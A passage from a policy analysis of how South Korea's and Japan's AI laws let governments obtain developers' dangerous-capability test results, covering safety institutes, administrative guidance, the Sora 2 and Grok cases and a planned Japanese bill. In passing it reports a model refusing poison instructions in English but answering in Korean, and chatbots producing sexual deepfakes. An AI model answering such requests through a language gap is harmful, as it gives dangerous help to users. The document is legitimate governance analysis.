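The group can only advise, and the National Assembly would have to approve any change to the fines or the investigation power because both are in the Act. MSIT can act alone on some smaller matters. For example, it could end the grace period for the safety duty, or state in its guideline that it will ask for an explanation whenever a model appears to exceed 10^26 FLOP and MSIT has received no results.

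### What the Korean AISI can learn

The Korean AISI gets its information mainly by testing AI systems itself, with their developers' permission. Article 12 of the Act gives the institute a legal basis, but safety results go to the minister. MSIT could presumably ask the institute to help interpret a submission, which would make sense because the institute's staff know how to judge a hacking test. Public accounts of the safety duty don't describe any requirement to share submissions with the institute.

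In an interview with ZDNet Korea on 19 November 2026, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that companies don't invite the institute to evaluate a model just because it wants to, and that South Korea needs to secure access before release through diplomacy and formal rules. The institute provides evidence but can't approve or stop a release. Companies and the government decide what to do with the evidence.

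It has nevertheless tested a range of systems. Kim said it had evaluated the safety of models in the government's project to build home-grown foundation models (large general-purpose models). It also helped evaluate AI systems before Kakao, a South Korean internet company, and the National Assembly deployed them, and it worked with a Singaporean research institution on testing AI agents.

These tests can reveal problems that a foreign developer's own tests miss. Kim said the same AI can get different safety results in English and Korean. A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison when asked in English but answer when asked in Korean, and a developer that tests mostly in English might never find out.

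But the models the institute can access aren't the ones of greatest concern. SK Telecom developed A.X K1 for the home-grown model project, so officials may know more about that model, which is at roughly 2% of the compute threshold, than about foreign models well above it. Voluntary access works best with companies that already want something from the government, such as funding or public contracts. A foreign laboratory with a worrying result may have no such reason to cooperate.

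Testing is also becoming more expensive. Kim said that to judge whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, evaluators now have to watch it find a weakness, enter a system and reach a target, rather than solve separate security puzzles. These longer tests need repeated runs and more computing power. The institute has asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks, so that a model can't damage other systems.

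On 12 November, the institute and MSIT also launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies concerned. It plans to open a public AI safety portal as early as the start of 2027. Volunteers can report problems they notice in released systems, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but not what an unreleased model did in a developer's laboratory.

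Kim also wants a procedure for reporting and cooperation when an AI accident abroad harms users in South Korea, so that Korean investigators can obtain the relevant information. He stressed the need for logs, which record what a user asked an AI to do and what the AI did. If the procedure also covered serious test results, the institute could learn of a danger before an accident happened.

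## What Japan's law lets the government ask, and what companies must answer

South Korea's ministry can demand documents once it suspects a breach of the AI Basic Act. Japan's AI Promotion Act imposes very few obligations that a company could breach. Companies have a general duty to cooperate when an official asks about their test results, but the Act doesn't define how much cooperation is enough.

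The government could get information through four of the Act's 28 articles. Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with government measures, Article 13 provides for guidelines, Article 16 provides for research into AI and its misuse, and Article 25 lets the AI Strategy Headquarters ask for help. The strength of each article depends largely on its verb. The table compares the English translation in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) with the Japanese text, since only the Japanese has legal force.

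| Article | Who has the duty or power | English | Japanese | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Universities and other research institutes | "endeavor to cooperate" | 協力するよう努める | Duty to try |
| 7 | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | "must cooperate" | 協力しなければならない | Full duty, but no penalty |
| 8 | Citizens | "endeavor … to cooperate" | 協力するよう努める | Duty to try |
| 13 and 16 | National government | "is to" | ものとする | Task for the government |
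| 25(1) | Headquarters, towards public bodies | "may request" | 求めることができる | Formal request |
| 25(2) | Headquarters, towards anyone else | "may ask for" | 依頼することができる | Invitation to help |

### What businesses must cooperate with

Article 7 uses しなければならない, the normal wording for imposing a duty in a Japanese statute. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) calls the article non-binding because companies face no penalty for ignoring it, and Oh-Ebashi (2025), a newsletter from a Japanese law firm, takes a similar view. That reading describes the practical risk well, but a company that refuses to cooperate still breaches a legal duty. Its lawyers would have to tell the board so, and someone harmed by its model might cite the refusal in court.

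The Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), which presented the draft bill to the bureau that checks government legislation, explains the stronger verb. Officials saw businesses as the link between research and everyday life, and wanted the bill to ask explicitly for their cooperation.

The weaker wording of Article 6 could matter for a laboratory that trains powerful models purely for research, because it would only have to try to cooperate. A developer that plans to sell its model probably can't rely on Article 6, because Article 7 covers anyone who "intends to" offer AI products or services. Article 7's duty can therefore apply while the developer is still testing.

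However, businesses only have to cooperate with the government's *measures*, so the government has to act first. Suppose the developer whose model broke into a simulated water plant is based in Tokyo. It has no duty to tell anyone. If the Cabinet Office surveys developers about their safety tests, the survey is a measure and the developer must cooperate with it. The developer could describe the water plant test in detail, or write that it tests all its models carefully. The second answer is unhelpful, but the Act gives officials no standard for rejecting it.

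### Why the guidelines don't fill the gap

Under Article 13, the national government is to establish guidelines in line with the purpose of international norms. According to the Cabinet Office's paper, these norms include the principles and code of conduct of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that the government approved its guidelines on 19 December 2025. The guidelines set out five principles, including good governance, transparency and adequate safety, but have no legal force.

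Article 7 probably doesn't make the guidelines binding. A lawyer could combine two articles to argue that it does, since the guidelines are a government measure and businesses must cooperate with government measures. But officials defended non-binding guidelines in the drafting paper because the international norms don't require governments to compel anyone. It would be odd if Article 7 made the guidelines compulsory only by implication.

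Even a company that followed such guidelines closely might tell the government little. The bill grew out of *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report that the AI Strategy Council and its study group of experts published on 4 February 2025. The experts wanted developers to share information about risks, but mainly with the companies that build on their systems and the people who use them. They also wanted to limit this sharing to what was truly necessary, partly because a system in development is not yet in use and research information is often confidential. Developers make many of their capability findings during development.

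### Does Article 16 cover a finding before anyone is hurt?

Under Article 16, the national government is to collect information on trends in AI development and use, analyse cases in which AI has infringed citizens' rights, and carry out other studies that help to promote AI. It then acts on the results by giving guidance, advice or information, or by taking "other necessary measures".

The second task, case analysis, almost certainly doesn't cover the water plant test. It covers 侵害が生じた事案, cases in which an infringement *has occurred*, and the drafting paper describes an investigation that follows such a case. The infringement must also come from a wrongful purpose or an inappropriate method. No water supply has failed in the test, and a developer that carefully tests its model in a simulation has neither a wrongful purpose nor an inappropriate method.

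The experts had recommended a wider power. Matsushita's *Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Japan* summarises their report as calling for the government to investigate both serious infringements and cases where one was highly likely. The second category might have covered a developer about to release the water plant model without safeguards. The case-analysis clause in Article 16 has no equivalent of "highly likely".

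Collecting information on trends is more promising. Officials expected to do this through questionnaires about the state of research and about how companies and public bodies use AI. The government could use a questionnaire to ask every large developer whether its models had shown dangerous abilities, what the tests involved and how often the models succeeded. Sending it every six months would provide some of the benefit of a filing duty without changing the law. Asking one company about one result is harder to describe as research into trends, although a follow-up question to a survey would probably be acceptable.

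The best basis for an individual inquiry may be the last task, because "other research and studies" could include almost anything. The research has to contribute to promoting AI, and a company could object that investigating its dangerous model does the opposite. Officials could reasonably reply that if fear keeps people from using AI, finding and fixing dangerous models promotes its use. Their drafting paper cites a survey of people who didn't want to use AI in future or felt unable to, and more than half gave worries about matters such as accuracy, safety or privacy as a reason.

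The government has more freedom to act once it knows about a danger. The drafting paper includes warnings about cases that *might* infringe people's rights among the measures the government can take. So it could warn water companies about the model before an attack, even though the case-analysis clause wouldn't yet let it investigate the model.

A finding could also lead to a stricter law through the Act's required review. Officials explained that they had in mind risks that were not yet apparent but later emerged or seemed likely to. If the government learned that a model could disable water supplies, that would be a good reason for such a review.

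### What the AI Strategy Headquarters can request

Article 25 gives the Headquarters two powers of different strength. Under one, it may request documents, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. The Cabinet Office's examples of these bodies include the Information-technology Promotion Agency, where the government set up the Japanese AISI in 2024. If the institute had tested a developer's model, the Headquarters could request the results from the agency, though a confidentiality agreement with the developer might complicate this.

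Before asking anyone else for cooperation, including private companies, the Headquarters must find it "particularly necessary". The verb also changes from 求める, to request or demand, to 依頼する, which people use when asking a favour or hiring someone. Officials expected to use this power mainly for hearings with outside experts. The wording follows Japan's Basic Act on Intellectual Property of 2002 almost exactly, and the Basic Act on Ocean Policy of 2007 has the same clause. The drafters reused a standard provision rather than designing one to obtain secret test results from a reluctant developer.

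The words are still broad enough to cover such a request. If the Headquarters asks a developer for its water plant results, answering is voluntary under Article 25, but Article 7 arguably makes cooperation compulsory. The two articles fit together best if the developer must respond and discuss the request in good faith but can decide which documents to hand over. On that reading, a developer would breach Article 7 by ignoring the request, but not by sending a summary and keeping the test records.

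Japan's freedom of information law might encourage a company to send more, because it generally lets officials withhold information that the company supplied voluntarily at their request, on a reasonable condition of confidentiality. As in South Korea, the law makes an exception for information that people need to protect their lives or health. A developer would therefore usually be wise to ask for a written promise of confidentiality before sending anything.

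### What the Act leaves out

The AI Promotion Act has no compute threshold, filing duty, deadline for reporting incidents, inspection power or penalties. Its definition of AI also sets no minimum size, so the duty to cooperate applies equally to a florist with a chatbot and a company training one of the world's largest models.

The experts described two alternatives in their interim report. The EU has additional duties for models above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order instructed companies developing potentially dangerous models above 10^26 FLOP to keep sending information to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the report came out. The experts questioned whether size was the right test, much as ITIF later did in South Korea. But their doubts don't explain why Japan's law has no filing duty, since the Diet could have based one on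 test results instead.

Other Japanese laws are stricter. The Personal Information Protection Commission can demand reports from companies that handle personal data and enter their premises, and a company that refuses or lies can be fined up to 500,000 yen. The commission could demand an explanation from a developer that discovered its model had revealed users' medical records, but the AI Promotion Act gives officials no similar power over a developer whose model could break into a water plant.

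### Why companies follow requests they could refuse

A letter asking a developer for its test results would probably be *administrative guidance*, advice or a request from an official body that the recipient isn't legally bound to follow. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 requires officials to rely on voluntary cooperation and forbids them to treat anyone unfavourably for refusing. Officials must also say clearly what they want and who is responsible for the request. The recipient of an oral request can generally ask for it in writing.

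The law sets these limits because companies have often found it hard to refuse guidance that is officially voluntary. In the 1970s, the city of Musashino in Tokyo asked property developers to follow its housing guidelines and refused to supply water to buildings whose developers didn't. The Supreme Court upheld the mayor's conviction for this in 1989. Few officials go so far, but companies know that the ministry making a request may later decide whether they get a licence, a subsidy or a public contract.

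A Japanese telecoms company that builds a language model may need radio licences and want public money for computing, and its executives will keep meeting the same government officials. Answering a question about a test may seem a small effort to make for a good relationship. Companies may also cooperate because they expect refusals to lead to a binding law, or because they want to do what the authorities consider right. The interim report describes Japanese companies as generally keen to comply with the law, and its experts believed that a statutory duty could influence behaviour even without a penalty.

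Guidance can therefore work well for capability findings if officials ask good questions. It can also be faster than South Korea's procedure, since an official can telephone a developer without first suspecting a breach. However, the developer decides how candid to be. A company that wants to please the ministry will reply promptly, but it may avoid volunteering a result that would worry officials.

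### Can the government publish a company's name?

The Act contains no wording about "naming and shaming" companies, though many accounts claim that it lets the government do so. The claim goes back at least to 20 January 2025, when Jiji Press reported the plans of unnamed officials in *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025). Under these plans, the bill would let the government investigate malicious uses of AI, advise the businesses involved and then publish their names, but it would contain no penalties or orders to improve.

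The Cabinet Office's drafting paper dates from the same month, and the draft bill attached to it has no clause on publishing names. The paper's explanation of Article 16 mentions warning the public but not naming businesses. Officials may have thought a general power to provide information was enough, or they may have dropped the idea of publishing names. According to Matsushita, the interim report recommended making the information from an investigation public. He expected this to include operators' names in serious cases.

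Since the Act passed, lawyers have disagreed about whether the government may publicly name businesses that don't comply. Chambers reports that the government may publish the name of a business that violates its obligations when it considers this necessary. Oh-Ebashi writes that naming uncooperative businesses has been suggested in policy discussions, but that there is "no formal mechanism yet" for it. Oh-Ebashi's account is closer to the text. Chambers' reading is still possible, because Article 16 lets the government provide information to "other people" as well as to companies, and a warning about a dangerous product may be useless without the name of its maker.

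An older case suggests that the government may not need an explicit power to publish information about a company. In 1996, the health ministry announced that radish sprouts from one producer might have caused a mass outbreak of food poisoning in the city of Sakai. The Tokyo High Court later accepted that the ministry could publish such information without specific statutory authority. It still awarded damages to the growers because the ministry had presented uncertain findings in a way that harmed them.

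The government's reason for publishing a name would therefore matter a great deal. If criminals used a chatbot to steal from pensioners, the government could probably name the chatbot lawfully so that people could protect themselves, provided its facts were right. But if it named a developer to punish it for declining to hand over test results, the developer could argue that this was the unfavourable treatment that the Administrative Procedure Act forbids.

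Naming companies is also a poor way to obtain capability findings. The government can't name a company over a result it has never heard of, and a developer that expects bad publicity has a reason not to disclose its results. As with fines, naming would be more useful against companies that refuse to answer a safety questionnaire than against those that report bad results. But the Diet should explicitly authorise this, given the doubts about using publicity as a punishment.

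### The government's reasons and the problem of foreign developers

The main reason for the Act's light touch was fear of discouraging innovation. The interim report warned that strict new rules might make Japanese companies too cautious about research and new services. It recommended that the law regulate only problems that companies couldn't be expected to solve voluntarily. It also raised concerns about arbitrary use of government power, and advised that requests for cooperation should respect due process and let companies predict what officials might ask.

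Existing law was expected to deal with many of the dangers. The interim report lists risks from AI beside the laws that apply to them. For example, the criminal code covers people who use AI to write computer viruses. These laws mostly punish misuse or compensate victims, so they wouldn't make a developer reveal that its model was good at writing viruses. The report lists "none" as the applicable law for the risk that humans lose control of an artificial general intelligence.

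Many people in Japan seem to want more protection. The interim report cites an international survey in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation. Only 13% thought that current laws made AI safe to use, the lowest share among the 17 countries surveyed. These answers make it harder to argue that voluntary cooperation is enough to win the public's trust, though they don't show that people wanted fines or filing duties.

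The most serious objection to a duty without a penalty concerns foreign developers, which provide most of the generative AI used in Japan. The experts acknowledged that distance could make it hard to get these companies to cooperate. They proposed considering a rule that clearly covered foreign businesses, and suggested dealing with them through any Japanese branches or representatives they had.

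The Act contains no such rule. Matsushita found the bill unclear on whether the government could investigate foreign operators. According to Chambers, Diet discussions later clarified that the Act was expected to apply to foreign companies. A foreign developer that serves Japanese customers should therefore assume Article 7 covers it. Unlike a large foreign company in South Korea, it doesn't have to appoint anyone in the country to receive a request.

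If the Cabinet Office emailed a foreign laboratory about a dangerous test result, and the laboratory offered its model online but had no Japanese office, the pressures that make administrative guidance effective would hardly exist. The laboratory would have no Japanese licence or subsidy to lose and wouldn't expect to meet the officials again. If it didn't reply, the government could write again, or perhaps warn the public if it had learned enough from someone else.

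A defender of the Act could answer that penalties wouldn't help much, because Japan, like South Korea, would struggle to collect a fine abroad. The largest foreign companies also have good reason to cooperate because they want Japanese customers and government contracts.

This is a reasonable answer for a company like OpenAI, which opened a Tokyo office in 2024, but not for a laboratory that wants nothing from Japan. Even a small penalty would change the advice lawyers give an established company. They would have to warn it that ignoring a South Korean order to submit safety results could bring a fine and a formal finding that it broke the law, but they could tell it to answer a Japanese request with a polite, general reply.

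## How Japan has used requests and voluntary reports since 2025

Since the AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025, Japan's government has publicly asked two foreign AI companies to change their products. It asked OpenAI to stop a video tool from copying anime characters, and X to stop the chatbot Grok from making sexual images of real people. Officials could see both problems online. It would be harder to make a request about a developer's unpublished test results, and there is no public sign that the government has done so.

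### Sora 2 and the anime characters

OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes short videos with sound from written instructions, on 30 September 2025. Users soon shared clips that closely resembled *Dragon Ball* and other famous anime. On 6 October, the Cabinet Office asked OpenAI to take measures against copyright infringement, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, told reporters about the request on 10 October.

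Masaaki Taira, then the digital minister, gave more detail on television two days later. Under OpenAI's system, rights holders had to ask the company not to use their characters. Taira said the government wanted OpenAI to get permission first, as The Japan Times (2025) reported. The government had also asked OpenAI to give rights holders a way to have videos deleted. Taira also said rights holders should be paid when people use their characters.

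The published accounts of the request mention no deadline and cite no article of the Act as its basis. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* reports that politicians warned OpenAI of possible action under Article 16, which covers government investigations. The request itself was therefore probably ordinary administrative guidance, for which officials don't need a specific article.

OpenAI responded with plans for stronger content filters, more openness about its training data and an opt-out system for rights holders, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2*. As described, these plans met only part of the government's request, because Taira had said the government wanted OpenAI to abandon the opt-out approach.

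*AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a policy paper from the AI subcommittee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party (自由民主党, LDP), says in its discussion of the spread of AI videos resembling well-known Japanese works that requests from the government and the party led to some improvements by foreign companies. OpenAI was also facing a public backlash at the time, so the improvements may not be due entirely to the Cabinet Office.

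### Grok and the sexual images

The Grok case is the clearest public use of the Act so far. On 6 January 2026, Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the government would assess sexual deepfakes (fake obscene images or videos of real people) under the Act (The Japan News, *Government to Investigate Sexual Deepfake Issue*, 2026). The assessment fits the case-analysis part of Article 16 because the people in the images had already suffered harm.

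By 16 January, the Cabinet Office had asked X to improve Grok's safeguards and sent the company written questions. According to The Straits Times' *Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny from Japan over sexualised images*, the questions concerned X's measures to prevent images that violate people's privacy, intellectual property and control over their own likeness. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for AI strategy, said all options, including legal steps, were open if nothing improved. The article gives no deadline for a reply.

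X had not answered by that day, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X’s AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026), which cites Reuters. It is unclear whether X answered later. xAI, the company behind Grok, had announced earlier that week that it was disabling sexualised images of real people, but Onoda objected that users could still make them.

xAI's change is weak evidence that Japan's request worked. Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok, and authorities in Canada, California and the EU were investigating, so the company had many governments to satisfy. X's silence is more worrying for Japan. The country is X's biggest overseas market, and a minister was discussing the case at a press conference. Still, X may simply have needed more time.

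Six months later, in July 2026, X received a more formal letter under a different law. The communications ministry told X, Google and three other platform operators that their reports on handling harmful posts were incomplete (Mahmud, 2026, *Japan tells X, Google to improve transparency on tackling harmful online content*). That law lists what the reports must contain, so officials could identify what was missing. They can also issue an order if a company ignores their recommendation without good reason. The AI Promotion Act contains no such list and gives officials no power to issue orders, so a vague answer about Grok would have been harder to reject.

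A third company gave its explanation to the ruling party. On 26 February 2026, TikTok's head of public policy in Japan briefed the LDP subcommittee about Seedance 2.0, a video generator from TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The party's record lists the meeting but not what he said. Because he was speaking to politicians, the government may have no record of his report.

| Case | Who asked | What they asked for | Legal basis | Deadline | Known answer and result |
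|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2, October 2025 | Cabinet Office | Protection against copyright infringement, with permission in advance | None reported; politicians raised Article 16 | None reported | OpenAI planned filters and an opt-out system |
| Grok, January 2026 | Cabinet Office | Better safeguards and answers to written questions | The AI law; the description fits Article 16 | None reported | No reply by 16 January; xAI restricted the images amid worldwide pressure |
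| Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | Not reported | A status report to the LDP | None reported | None reported | TikTok reported in person |

### Has anyone asked about a dangerous ability?

None of these cases concerned a capability finding. Sora 2 could imitate anime, which is a capability in a loose sense, but anyone with the app could discover that.

Japan had reason to make a different kind of request in April 2026. According to the LDP's paper, news emerged that month that Anthropic's model Mythos could find large numbers of unknown weaknesses in major software on its own, and that the company had held it back from general release for security reasons. Japanese officials might have wanted to know which programs Mythos could break into, how often it succeeded, and whether Japanese banks or power companies used those programs. There is no public record of the government using Article 16 to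 request this information.

The government did respond to the danger in its policy plans. Nation Thailand's *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks* reports that on 19 June the government published a draft revision of its AI strategy, which was prepared with models such as Mythos in mind and emphasised the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Officials may also have spoken to Anthropic privately, which would be sensible when publishing the details could help attackers.

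The LDP wants the National Cybersecurity Office to collect the safety information that developers publish, including system cards (reports that accompany new models and often include test results) and reports on how criminals misuse AI. The office would assess the risks and share its conclusions within government. This would take little work and be useful, because a good system card can contain more about a model's abilities than a company would write in reply to a vague written request. But developers would still choose what to publish and when.

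Politicians also get information from developers in meetings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to the LDP's AI lawmakers on 29 October 2025, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg did so on 17 March 2026. The party lists Amodei's subjects as Anthropic's history, its vision for responsible AI and its business plans in Japan. Legg discussed Japan's prospects and AI with human-level general abilities. Discussing such subjects is normal when an executive visits, but it doesn't replace asking about a particular test.

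### The AI Basic Plan and the guidelines

Japan's first AI Basic Plan, which the Cabinet adopted on 23 December 2025, sets out what ministries should do about AI but doesn't create reporting duties for companies. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi was already asking for a fuller version to be ready by the following summer. According to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026), officials then divided the work into six subjects, including legal and institutional reform and a stronger AI Safety Institute (AISI). They held three meetings on the institute between 18 February and 30 March 2026.

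The Cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July 2026. As One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) explains, the plan commits the government to reviewing its AI rules, including the AI Promotion Act, "actively and constantly". This goes further than the Act's review clause because officials no longer need to wait for a problem to become obvious.

The law firm warns companies not to assume they can do nothing because the Act has no penalties. It argues that two sets of non-binding guidelines largely determine what is expected of a responsible company. These are the Article 13 guidelines from December 2025 and the AI Business Guidelines from the communications and economy ministries, which published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

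The AI Business Guidelines are the more useful of the two for a company with a capability finding. Since their first edition in 2024, they have asked developers of advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima Process code of conduct. The code asks developers to test their systems before and after release. It also encourages them to share information responsibly with governments and others, such as evaluation reports and information on dangerous capabilities.

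The code therefore describes the situation of the developer whose model broke into a simulated water plant, but it doesn't specify a recipient for the report, a deadline or a minimum level of detail. It calls for companies to share information "as appropriate", so a company could decide that telling its own customers was enough.

In August 2026 the government created a more clearly defined voluntary system by adopting a code on generative AI and intellectual property. The code covers domestic companies and foreign companies that offer AI in Japan. Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) explains that companies that accept all or part of the code notify the government, then publish what kinds of data they used to train their models and how they collected it. Rights holders can ask for more information under certain conditions.

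Companies can refuse, but the government expects them to publicly explain why. Jiji Press's *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* (2026) calls this approach "comply or explain" and says the draft code was based on the AI Promotion Act. The government could use the same method for safety tests. A large developer would either tell the Cabinet Office how its model performed on a list of hacking and biology tests or explain why it wouldn't. A company could still give a poor excuse, but others would at least know that it hadn't reported its results.

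### The Hiroshima Process reports

Developers can also describe their safety work in public reports to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD launched this system in February 2025 to show how companies apply the Hiroshima code. Any organisation that develops advanced AI can take part. About 20 did so in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Japanese companies NTT and Fujitsu. The OECD published their reports that April.

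Participants answer a questionnaire with seven sections, on subjects ranging from security to the labelling of AI-generated content. In the first section, which matters most for capability findings, companies describe how they define and identify risks, how they test whether a system is ready to leave development, what measurements they use, and whether outside experts take part. The questionnaire's example of such testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do something harmful.

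These questions are about a company's methods, so the company can answer all of them without disclosing any results. An official could still use the answers to ask a good follow-up question.

Because the reports are public, a careful company will also keep its answers general. But publication also lets officials in any country compare companies without requesting information. If a developer describes no tests for biological dangers while its competitors describe several, officials have an obvious reason to write to it about the omission.

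The system is also too slow to warn of a new danger, because the OECD asks participants to update their answers once a year. If the water plant developer updated its report in April 2027 and ran the test in May, its next report would be due 11 months later, by which time the model might have been on sale for most of a year. Even that report might not name the model, because the questionnaire covers the company as a whole.

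### What the Japanese AISI can find out

The Japanese AISI is the natural place in government to send a technical finding, because its staff study how to test AI. The government set it up in February 2024, and the institute published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming that September. It has also joined tests organised by an international network of similar institutes, including one of how well publicly available models followed their safety rules in ten languages, Japanese among them.

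Such tests can produce new findings about publicly available models without the developer's help. To test an unreleased model, the institute needs the developer to provide access. Anthropic signed a cooperation agreement with the institute in October 2025. Public descriptions of the agreement cover evaluation methods and emerging trends in AI, but include no commitment to hand over unpublished results. There is no public sign that any developer regularly hands over such results.

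The LDP thinks the institute needs to be much stronger. The party's AI subcommittee heard from the institute's director, Akiko Murakami, in November 2025 and prepared an emergency proposal the following month. In its May 2026 paper, the party asks the Cabinet Office to benchmark the size and quality of the institute's staff against the UK's AI Security Institute. It recommends more secondments from ministries, secure funding, and high, flexible salaries to attract technical experts from Japan and abroad.

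With better staff, the government could run difficult tests itself and recognise an evasive answer from a company. Someone who has tested hacking abilities, for example, would know to ask how many attempts a model made and whether a person helped it. But more staff wouldn't give the institute a right to see the answer. In the same paper, the LDP also calls for at least doubling the staff of the Cabinet Office's AI policy team, which supports the AI Strategy Headquarters.

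### The LDP's proposal for penalties

In a paper dated 19 May 2026, the LDP asked the Cabinet Office to *consider* effective measures, including penalties, against "malicious" businesses that don't follow requests under Article 16. Some summaries make the proposal sound firmer than this. In the meantime, the LDP wants officials to make active use of their existing powers. In the chapter on creative work, for example, it urges them to ask about safeguards and training data at companies whose tools often produce infringing content.

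Its main argument is that Japan must not know less than other governments in an emergency. According to the paper, the United States, European countries and China have broader powers to demand information. If a model started attacking computers around the world, Japanese officials might be waiting for a voluntary reply while other governments were reading the developer's records. This is a good argument for penalties, although enforcing them abroad would be difficult.

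The party also rejects the usual practice of waiting for serious harm before changing the law, arguing that AI now develops too fast for that. This argument supports a duty to report capability findings, but the paper doesn't quite propose one. It asks the Cabinet Office to keep studying whether companies whose AI becomes important social infrastructure should report on their *systems for ensuring safety*. As in South Korea, a company could describe such a system without reporting what its tests found.

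The word "malicious" would also limit the penalties. A company that ignored three letters about an obvious danger might count as malicious, but one that promptly sent two pages of generalities probably wouldn't, even though officials would learn little more from its reply than from silence.

### The bill the government is preparing

By November 2026 the government had gone further than the party's paper. A new council on AI and digital reform, which first met on 22 October, had a review of the AI Promotion Act on its list of issues, according to *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A Cabinet Office working group discussed a first draft of the changes on 11 November. The draft combined safety duties for AI above a certain level of performance with reports to the government, recommendations and orders backed by penalties, according to the same site's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討*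 (2026).

A week later the group had an outline that was more specific about the dangers. *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026), also from 日本時事新聞, describes duties for providers of powerful AI that criminals or terrorists could use for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Companies, including foreign ones, would be punished only for failing to report or disobeying an order, so they wouldn't be fined just because a model proved dangerous.

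The government presented an outline of the bill on 27 November. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), which carries a Jiji Press report, says the bill would require AI operators to report "serious incidents". Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) describes a wider duty to notify the government of serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Infobae relies on another outlet's reading of the document, so the bill's exact wording is needed to confirm the scope of the duty.

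The difference could decide whether companies in Japan must report capability findings. If they had to report only incidents, the developer would not have to disclose the water plant test. If they also had to report concrete risks, the developer might have to tell the government, especially if it discovered the ability after release and knew that users could get around its safeguards. The developer's lawyer would argue that a successful simulation shows only a general danger. The bill could settle this by giving examples of test results that count as concrete risks.

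Timing could be an even bigger obstacle. According to Infobae, the outline would cover a service only if it was powerful and had enough users in Japan to pose a risk. The government might use training compute to measure how powerful a service is, and it hasn't set a number for users. A model still in the laboratory has no users, so its developer might not have to report anything until after release, when it would be too late to delay the release.

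The power to demand reports could be more useful, because a company covered by the new duties could face a penalty for ignoring a request. Cooperation would otherwise remain voluntary. An official who had heard about the water plant test could then ask for the results and expect an answer. Infobae reports that, according to the outline, some unnamed companies haven't cooperated with government inquiries.

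The procedure for breaches of the safety duties themselves would be slower. The government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason, and punish the company only if it disobeyed the order. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the outline contains no figure. If Nikkei is right, the maximum would be about 31 times South Korea's, though still a small sum for OpenAI or Google.

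Some companies in the earlier cases might not face these penalties, because the new duties are aimed at services that could cause broad harm to society, such as by helping people carry out cyberattacks. A small image generator used to make sexual deepfakes might stay under the voluntary system, so officials could still be left waiting for answers.

The outline also leaves open how quickly companies would have to report. It mentions California's usual 15 days and the 72 hours in laws due to apply in New York and Illinois in 2027. The government has not decided whether officials should be able to inspect companies' premises, but the outline suggests limiting any such power and protecting trade secrets. The Japanese AISI might carry out technical investigations, which would give it a much better chance of seeing unpublished test results than it has now.

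The government plans a public consultation and, according to Infobae, intends to submit the bill to the Diet during the ordinary session of 2027. The current Act applies until the Diet passes the bill and the new duties take effect.

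## Three findings followed through both laws

Japan's new bill hasn't passed and South Korea's Notice is still a draft, so the current rules apply to a developer with a worrying result. Reporting obligations under those rules differ across three cases: a US company discovers before release that its model is dangerously good at hacking, an AI agent gets into a government website, and a small Korean or Japanese model develops a dangerous skill.

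In the table, † marks an answer that depends on the draft Notice, and ‡ marks one that depends on an apparently untested reading of the law.

| Case | Country | Who has to report? | What, and by when? | Penalty for silence | How else could the government find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability found before release | South Korea | Nobody before release; then the developer, if the model meets all three conditions ‡ | Results of its safety work; no known due date | Up to 30 million won, but only for ignoring an order | The developer's announcement, foreign governments |
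| Hacking ability found before release | Japan | Nobody, unless the government asks | Whatever the request covers; no deadline in the Act | None | The developer's announcement, foreign governments |
| Agent enters a government website | South Korea | The developer, if the Act covers the agent and the entry is a safety incident †‡ | Three reports, the first within 24 hours of awareness † | Up to 30 million won, but only for ignoring an order † | The hacked ministry, if it notices |
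| Agent enters a government website | Japan | No duty on the developer, unless the government asks | Whatever the request covers; no deadline in the Act | None | The hacked ministry, if it notices |
| Small model gains a dangerous skill | South Korea | Nobody | Nothing | None | Tests by the Korean AISI, customers, employees |
| Small model gains a dangerous skill | Japan | Nobody, unless the government asks | Whatever the request covers; no deadline in the Act | None | Tests by the Japanese AISI, customers, employees |

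### A US developer's model crosses its own cyber threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a model at that level as able to find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The company had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the model reaching this level. It began offering the model to a limited group of organisations on 3 September.

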